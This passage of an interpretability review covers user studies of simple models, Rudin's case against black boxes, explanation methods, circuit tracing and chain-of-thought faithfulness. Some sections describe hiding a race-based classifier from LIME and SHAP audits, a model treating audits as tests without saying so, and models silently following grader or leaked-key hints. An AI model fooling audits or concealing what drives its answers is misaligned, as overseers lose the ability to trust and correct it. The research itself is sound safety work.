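A loan officer or a doctor needs to know when to rely on a model's output, but rarely needs to predict it, since the computer supplies it. In the apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's figure unchanged.

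Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. The reason is visible in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom even if there is only one bedroom. Yet people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to the model's price than people who did not.

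Three further experiments, with 2,550 new participants, looked into this:

- With prices scaled down to typical American levels, the result was the same.
- When participants gave their own estimates before they met the model, seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. They still followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more than the eight-feature black box.
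- In the last experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's output first. Seeing the weights again made them worse at correcting its mistakes, but the difference disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. They also considered *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could see the weights were good at guessing the model's inflated price, and may then have stayed close to it. But the effect appeared again in the last experiment, which did not ask people to guess the model's price, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

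The experimenters themselves had found the model's weak point by looking at the weight on bathrooms, and they used it to design the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. So visible weights did help people who studied the model in order to find its mistakes.

Later research on other kinds of explanation also finds little benefit for decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles with 7,706 participants, compared people who received a model's advice and an explanation with people who received only the advice. The explanations improved performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis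 of nine articles had reported a positive overall effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved people's reliance on advice.

Haag did not compare model classes, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether people make better decisions with a linear model than with a network. It does make the apartment result less surprising, since explanations in general seem to add little beyond the advice itself.

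### Feeling that one understands

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found that people working in education and people working in real estate both rated simple models as significantly more confusing than black boxes. There were 168 participants from each field. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real-estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one simple model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations.

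Participants were also asked to predict the model's output for one case and to name the feature that had the most influence on its output overall. There was no significant difference between simple models and black boxes on either task. The tree diagram was particularly misleading about which feature was most important. In the housing study, 30 of the 76 people who saw it chose one feature, 24 chose another and 20 a third, whereas 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula agreed on one feature. Bell and colleagues report that many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its ends.

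They conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, much as they can use a television. The experiment supports this only in part. Everyone, including those with a black box, saw a list of how important each feature was, so the black boxes came with some explanation. A teacher may also expect a student with poor first-year grades to fail, and so predict the model's output without learning anything about the model. Slack and colleagues ruled this out by using synthetic data. The experiment also asked only one question per task for each model, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were equally easy to understand.

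Seeing inside a model can also raise or lower people's confidence in it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, used a linear model that rated the mood of a text by giving weights to 600 words. One version showed only the overall rating, and another also coloured each word according to its weight. The colours made some people think the model was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. According to Springer and Whittaker, the colours reassured people who had been surprised by the rating, but made the model's flaws more noticeable to people who already had a theory of how it worked. The model's ratings were rather inaccurate, so some of the lost confidence was justified.

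### Why the results differ

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures predicting a model, relying on it and feeling that one understands it separately, and the imaginary lender's rule gives good reasons to expect these measures to diverge. A loan officer needs only arithmetic to predict that the lender will refuse an applicant with 3 points, one short of the threshold. To notice that the refusal is a mistake, the officer has to know something that is not in the rule, for instance that the applicant's account is new only because the bank recently moved its customers to a new system. Whether the officer then overrides the rule depends on how far they trust their own judgement. An officer may also find a bare "refuse" less confusing than a formula because it contains less information to make sense of.

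So a person can be good at working out a model's output without being any better at judging it. The experiments support the claim that people find small trees and short formulas easier to simulate, but they give much less support to the idea that this helps people tell when the model is wrong.

### Lay people, artificial tasks and short sessions

Defenders of simple models can object that most of these participants were members of the public who spent under an hour with a model they would never see again. Bell and colleagues recruited people from the relevant professions, but these recruits spent nine or ten minutes on average, and their answers affected no real student or house. A doctor who uses one scorecard for months has time to learn its weights and find out where it fails. The additive model of pneumonia deaths was useful to people who knew how hospitals treat asthma, and an experiment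 with untrained participants would probably not have shown that benefit.

Some evidence suggests that people learn simple models by using them. In a pilot for the apartment study, participants estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's, presumably because they had begun to apply the weights themselves. Months of practice might strengthen this effect. A user who has learned the weights can predict the model's output easily, but may be less able to offer an independent opinion when the model is wrong. Only tests with experienced users could show which effect is larger.

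The artificial tasks are easier to defend. Slack and colleagues call theirs a lower bound, because a model that people cannot work through in a simple exercise should not count as interpretable. They also describe a realistic use, in which a defence lawyer checks a client's risk score and argues about how it would change if one fact were different. But a model that passes such a test may still not help with real work. Explanations have not always done better on more realistic tasks, either. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that explanations of black-box models did not help people detect fraud or match papers with reviewers.

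Because experiments with people are expensive, some researchers now replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict the explained model's output without using the explanation. When that happens, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

Long studies with experts would be the best test of whether a hospital or bank should prefer simple models for its own staff. They would be less informative about the people the decisions affect. A refused loan applicant has no training, sees the lender's rule perhaps once, and has to make sense of it alone, much like the participants in these experiments.

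## Whether a simple model can replace a complex one

A bank or court that uses a small model does not have to explain a large one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such institutions should usually choose the small model and would seldom lose much accuracy by doing so.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that interpretability means different things in different fields, and that a model is interpretable if its developer has constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people already know about the subject. The developer might allow only a few features, or require the predicted risk of default to rise with the number of missed payments. For tables of meaningful features, Rudin often recommends *sparse* models, which have few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at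 once. The argument therefore applies only to constrained models, which excludes many linear models and trees, such as a linear model with 5,000 weights.

The next premise is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. So it differs on some inputs, and a reader cannot tell which ones. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten.

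This is true of imitations, but some post hoc explanations do not imitate anything. "With a steady income you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a neural network, and the bank can check it by running the network again. Rudin's other objections to such counterfactuals are good reasons to call them incomplete, but not to call them wrong. She points out that the bank cannot know whether an applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job, and that a counterfactual does not help a judge who wants to adjust a risk score for a fact missing from the database.

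The third premise is that simple models usually lose little accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, which is easier when people can follow the model.

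Rudin concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, because under the stronger one a regulator would have to decide how close in accuracy counts as equal, and an equally accurate interpretable model may exist that nobody has found.

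### A secret score and a three-rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score that gave the dataset of Florida defendants its name. American courts use it in bail and parole decisions. It is proprietary and takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Florida data:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
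- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS finds the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. So the method gives up some accuracy to keep the list short, but Rudin claims that it loses very little on data like these. On the Broward County records, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of predicting arrests that did not happen and of missing arrests that did.

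The short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. With three entries, the figure is 3%. (Not every error changes the score.)

The comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it first appears, because COMPAS is a black box mainly due to its secrecy. Experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. The example shows that a court can do without a secret score, at least in one Florida county, but not that three rules can match a neural network. Rudin relies on other studies for that claim, in which interpretable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

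Two models with equal error rates can also make different predictions about the same people. The list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, while COMPAS may rate some of these men as low-risk. Many people would object to a rule that depends so heavily on age and sex, but a defence lawyer can see the rule and raise that objection.

Outsiders had to guess how COMPAS produced its scores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history. Including race could therefore improve a linear model's fit even if COMPAS does not use race at all.

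### Why a simple model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was really grading CART, a 1984 procedure that does not search for the best tree, and that the other simple models he had in mind were linear models. Rudin also counts additive models as simple and considers them far better at prediction than linear ones.

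Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman at the time. He found that every model with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test data, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception.

Breiman also noticed that many datasets allow many different models with about the same error, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give different accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use it to argue that accurate simple models should be common. They define the Rashomon set of a class as all its models f with

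L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ,

where L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra loss the developer will tolerate. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

To prove a version of this, they assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within δ. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models with nearly the best accuracy.

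The result depends mostly on the assumption about δ. If every good complex model has a simple one very close to it, so does the best model, and its simple neighbour will be nearly as accurate, provided that a small change in the outputs changes the loss only a little. This holds however many other good models there are. A larger Rashomon set helps because the simple models can then be further apart. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

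A large number of good models would not be enough to guarantee that one of them is simple. If 1% of all models were in the Rashomon set and the simple ones were a random sample of 526, the chance that none of them was in the set would be 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%. But Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial, and the shares they estimated were far below 1%. The largest were around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰, for trees of depth seven on 38 tabular datasets. They counted a tree as in the set if its error was within five percentage points of the best they had found.

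The experiments still support the practical advice. On the datasets with the largest shares, five algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees, had training results within about five percentage points of each other. Developers can therefore run several standard methods and treat similar results as a sign that a simple model is worth looking for. That model may still not be accurate enough, since a gap of five percentage points would mean 5,000 more mistakes for a bank with 100,000 applicants.

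Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain when to expect large Rashomon sets. The main cause is noise, which here means that people with the same record can have different outcomes. A flexible model easily fits chance patterns in noisy training data and then does badly on new cases, so the developer switches to a simpler class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that a simpler class tends to contain a larger share of good models. Loan defaults and reoffending are noisy. Image recognition is much less noisy, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

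### Equally good models, different answers

Models that are about equally accurate can produce different explanations for a decision, as the additive models trained on the Florida data did. This also happens between model classes. In 2018 FICO released loan records for a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Several interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes, including a decision tree with seven leaves and an accuracy of about 72%. Rudin and colleagues then measured how much the loss of different models increased when they shuffled the values of one feature.

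| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score shuffled | Recent credit inquiries shuffled | Share of revolving credit in use shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, which are between two and three percentage points. But a lender with the logistic regression would say that credit use matters most, and a lender with the additive model would say that it does not matter at all. (The additive model adds up scores within groups of related features and then combines the groups.)

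Two equally accurate rules can even give the same applicant different decisions. Suppose the imaginary lender raises the weight on home ownership from 1 to 2, making the rule 3a + 2b + 2c + 2d ≥ 4. The change affects only homeowners without a steady income who have either a clean payment record or an old account, but not both. If exactly half of such borrowers repaid in the past, refusing them all and approving them all produce the same number of mistakes, so the two rules are equally accurate. The applicant who was refused with 3 points now has 4 and gets the loan. The lender has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either rule, and this arbitrary choice is most likely to affect the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

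The number of candidates can be large. For the Florida data, one algorithm listed the 1,365 best sparse decision trees. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can look through the list and choose a tree that fits their knowledge of the field or treats groups more equally, with almost no loss of accuracy. Complex models have the same problem, but less visibly. Rudin and colleagues cite work on medical images and health records in which changing only the random seed used in training dramatically changed a model's behaviour.

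So multiplicity is no reason to prefer a black box, but it does limit how much a simple model can explain to the person concerned. A court can show a defendant the tree it used and the path that led to the decision. But if another tree in the list would have led to release, the defendant can reasonably ask why the court did not choose that one. The people who chose the tree have to answer, because the tree does not show why it was chosen.

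### Tabular benchmarks in 2026

Rudin's 2025 essay states that neural networks have not "made a dent" in many noisy problems and cannot do so. *Tabular foundation models*, a new kind of network described in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), make that claim harder to defend. Developers train these models in advance, often on synthetic tables. To make a prediction, such a model takes in the labelled rows of a new table together with the new case, and needs no further training. Following its calculation by hand would involve both the network's weights and all of those rows.

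These models now lead TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. It ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. An untuned random forest is set at 1,000 points, and on the usual scale a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports ratings of 997 for a tuned linear model, 1,427 for a tuned ensemble of boosted trees (LightGBM), and 1,850 for the pretrained model EXAONE-Tabular without any tuning.

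This is strong evidence that some methods do better than others on tabular data, but weaker evidence against Rudin, for three reasons. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a low-rated model could have lost ten comparisons out of eleven by only a tenth of a percentage point each. A plain linear model is not the kind of simple model Rudin means. The results also mix noisy and less noisy problems. The leaderboard tables in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on another pretrained model, group the datasets by size and type of task, but not by noise.

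*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods differed greatly in performance. Explainable boosting machines, the tree-based additive models that Chang and colleagues recommend, ranked first, ahead of *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula. Ordinary linear models and single trees did clearly worse. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about loans and bail, the boosting machines led slightly and the results of most other methods overlapped. This fits Rudin's view that people underestimate simple models when they test only the plainest ones, though the study did not include black boxes.

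These results fit less well with Rudin's hopes for optimised trees. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary step-by-step procedure, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax", though it matters little to a bank that trains a model once a year.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, although they remain competitive on small datasets. A complex model can sometimes help the simpler one reduce this loss. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pretrained model to find the combinations that an additive model should include. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation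 Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs the curves of an additive model directly.

The best evidence for a particular decision therefore comes from comparing the simple and complex models on its own data. Rudin and colleagues recommend training black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a modern interpretable method. If the pretrained model is right about 74% of borrowers and a scorecard about 73.5%, the case for the scorecard is strong. If the gap were five percentage points, using the scorecard would mean wrongly refusing many more people or giving them loans they cannot repay, and some of them might prefer the more accurate model.

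### When conditions change

A benchmark can also exaggerate the advantage of a complex model, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out when a linear model will do better in a new setting. In a simple case, the outcome in the training data follows a linear part plus a nonlinear part g, and only a fraction α of g remains in the new setting. A flexible model that has learned g perfectly is off by (1 − α)g there, while a linear model that ignores g is off by αg, so the linear model is more accurate whenever α is below one half.

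The drop in risk at 332 in the intensive care records is an example of a pattern with α = 0, since it would not appear at a hospital that handled missing measurements differently. But using a simple model does not always prevent such errors. A linear model needs only one weight to learn that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, so it can repeat that mistake at a new hospital as easily as a neural network can. Lin and colleagues also stress that a flexible model should outperform a simple one if the nonlinear pattern is stable.

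### Images, language and open-ended tasks

No small model comes close to the best neural networks at recognising images, translating text or writing programs. The inputs are pixels or words, which mean little individually, so they are not suitable features for a model that relies on a short weighted list.

For images, Rudin proposes constraining the network itself. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the final step of the model's actual computation, and Rudin reports that the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. The design makes the model more readable, but the model is still complex because a large network computes the similarities. A reader can see which throats were matched,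 but not why the network scored them as similar.

Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions to their preference for interpretable models where there is no practical way to build one, where nobody needs a reason, or where the model is 100% accurate. The first exception covers most work with language today and much work with images, some of it as consequential as a loan or bail decision. Rudin describes a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Since a scorecard can't be used to read x-rays, a hospital would have had to find out what the network was doing to avoid that mistake.

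## What can be explained about a neural network

When no simple model is good enough, any explanation has to come from the neural network itself. Developers can alter the input and see how the output changes, or study the network's internal calculations. If the network produces text, they can also read the reasons it writes for its answers.

### Changing the input and watching the output

LIME and SHAP need no access to a model's internals. To explain the output for a case x, they make many altered copies of x, run the model f on each copy, and fit a linear model g to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that both methods minimise as

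Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · πₓ(x′) + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies x′, πₓ is a weight based on how close each copy is to x, and Ω penalises a complicated g. The weights of g are the explanation. LIME sets πₓ and Ω by rule of thumb, while SHAP chooses them so that the result approximates the Shapley value.

Gradient methods need access to the network's internals. They calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes. For an image, the result is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that affect the output most. One variant, *Gradient × Input*, multiplies each rate of change by the input's value. Another, *SmoothGrad*, averages the rates over noisy copies of the image, and a third, *Integrated Gradients*, adds them up along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

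These methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use them at work, and 21 had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees minded when two methods picked different top features or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches almost identically, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

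Some of this disagreement arises even for linear models. The imaginary lender's score is 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d, and the refused applicant has a clean payment record and a home. The gradient is (3, 2, 2, 1), which ranks steady income first, while Gradient × Input gives (0, 2, 0, 1), which ranks the clean record first. Both are right, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, and Gradient × Input shows where the applicant's 3 points came from. For a linear score, SmoothGrad always matches the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference always matches Gradient × Input. On records of Florida defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that methods within each of these pairs agreed strongly and methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, for logistic regression as well as for a network.

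In practice, it is hard to know which explanation method to believe. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Anyone can check an attribution for the lender's score against the formula, but a large network has no comparable reference. One substitute is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may replace a missing feature with a correlated one that the original hardly used.

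### An innocent explanation for a racist model

A dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies that LIME makes by adding random noise to every feature. These copies often look unlike any real person, so a second model can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone when the input looked like a real defendant, and from an invented feature unrelated to race when it looked like an altered copy.

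LIME ranked the invented feature first for every test defendant. In one example, the trick changed the weight on race from −0.42 to 0, although the classifier's decisions on real defendants stayed the same. A version aimed at SHAP made the invented feature rank first for 84% of defendants and kept 91% of the original decisions. The trick requires recognising altered copies fairly reliably, which an ordinary random forest could do.

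This is sabotage, so it does not show that LIME misleads an honest developer in the same way. But a regulator with access only to a model's outputs cannot clear the model based on these explanations. A much simpler check would have exposed this classifier, because it rated every African American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Simple models have an advantage here, because a court that published a three-rule list could not hide the use of race this way.

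### Tracing the steps inside a language model

A list of what each unit in a network does would not be very useful, because most units respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses a trained substitute for part of the network, called a *transcoder*. It learns to reproduce the output of the layers that process each word, using millions of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers call the units features, but this report calls them "internal features" to distinguish them from inputs such as income.

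To explain one output, the method runs the prompt, swaps in the internal features, and adds a correction wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's. It also holds fixed the network's *attention*, the part that moves information from one word to another. With all this fixed, the strength of the link from internal feature s to internal feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

the activity of s times a weight, much like one term of the lender's sum. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the substitute with its corrections behaves identically to the original only on the given input, so the graph is a local explanation.

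*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contains a more direct shortcut to the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

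That is better evidence of faithfulness than any of the tests on LIME or SHAP, because the graph predicted the effect of a specific change inside the network, and a plausible but false account of the steps probably would not have. The same paper reports that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, internal features for the final word ("rabbit") can be active before the second line begins, and that changing them changes the ending. But such features appeared in only about half the poems examined.

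### How much of the behaviour the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other figures measure the substitute itself. Without corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original half the time, on prompts chosen to leave out easy predictions. With corrections, the outputs always match, so two scores measure how much the substitute depends on the corrections. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to important nodes in the graph that comes from something other than a correction. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence that can be followed all the way from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues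 report scores of 0.80 and 0.61 for a representative graph.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reported average scores of 0.902 and 0.617 for a new kind of transcoder, the highest of the four transcoders it compared. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, but well over a third of the influence in the newer graphs still cannot be followed from start to finish. The scores are imperfect measures of understanding. The transcoder with the second-highest replacement score reproduced the network's calculations least accurately of the four. It scored well because it kept more internal features active per word (452, compared with 360 for the top scorer), which gave the influence more paths to follow.

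Interventions also gave mixed results. The influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The same changes made in the substitute and in the original had similar effects after one layer, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

A graph can also score well but omit the step that most needs explaining. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes this choice to an internal feature that is active on correct answers, but it doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later. In the graph for a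 request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

Small models on narrow tasks are easier to explain, though they have not been fully explained either. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 internal features account for most of how the language model Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 ordinary units are needed to account for half. Yet removing the corrections for what the features miss severely disrupts the model.

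The work is also slow. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. *ADAG* (2026) groups and labels nodes automatically, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relied on human experts to work out the final circuit.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

A *circuit* is a part of a network that performs some task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find circuits in ordinary layered networks. A circuit is *sufficient* if it produces the network's output with all the other units switched off.

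The second lender, who approves anyone with a job and a clean record or with a guarantor and a deposit, could use a network with two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1),

and approve if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1. For an applicant with all four features, either unit is a sufficient circuit by itself. Switching off the first unit changes nothing, and a researcher who tested only this applicant might conclude that it plays no part. For an applicant with only a job and a clean record, it is indispensable.

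Even deciding whether a large network contains a sufficient circuit of a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. The difference between these two problems helps explain why a circuit can pass every test on a dataset and then fail on other inputs.

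A computer can easily find a sufficient circuit and just one unit that the circuit cannot do without. It switches off units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit switched off is essential to the circuit that remained just before that step. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that some automatic methods give useful results because they in effect solve this easier problem. The circuits these methods find may contain superfluous units and may not work on other inputs.

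These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Building the attribution graphs mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't involve searching for the smallest circuit.

### Translating internal states into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes a more direct method. One language model is trained to describe a network's internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description conveyed more about the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests, although it did not write this in its output. Other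 methods supported this interpretation.

A description that allows a good reconstruction can still contain false claims. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions can be partly false and vary with the layer examined, and recommends independent checks before an auditor relies on them. They are probably most useful as leads for further investigation.

### The reasons a model writes for itself

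Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is the easiest explanation to obtain, and it seems to be what a refused applicant would want. Researchers test whether it is faithful by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. With the five text hints, models switched to that answer 10,276 times, presumably because of the hint. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

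| Hint | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

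Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was almost unrelated to the number of parameters it used per word.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases before consulting other judges, gave 82.6% overall. For one model it gave 98.9%, compared with 68.3% from the first judge. A 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which had a rate of 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement. But no version of the test supports treating the written reasoning as a complete list of what affected the answer.

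People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so a reply that gives only the choice is not necessarily evidence of suppression.

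*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a better objection to the whole design, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might work through real arguments for option C and reach its answer through them, even though the professor's opinion led it to favour those arguments. Its account would then be incomplete, but what it did include would be true. A mention can also mislead, if the model brings up the professor only in a final check that made no difference to the answer.

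Researchers need to find out what each step of a model's written reasoning does. *Thought Branches* (2025) reruns a model from different points in its reasoning, which can distinguish a hint that causes one bad step from a slight bias that builds up over many steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds attribution graphs for selected parts of the reasoning and looks for mismatches between the graphs and the text.

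### Class, size or current methods

One sentence completely explains the second lender's two-unit network, so not every neural network is opaque. But computing guaranteed explanations for neural networks is hard in the worst case, and the circuit results extend this to a network's internal parts.

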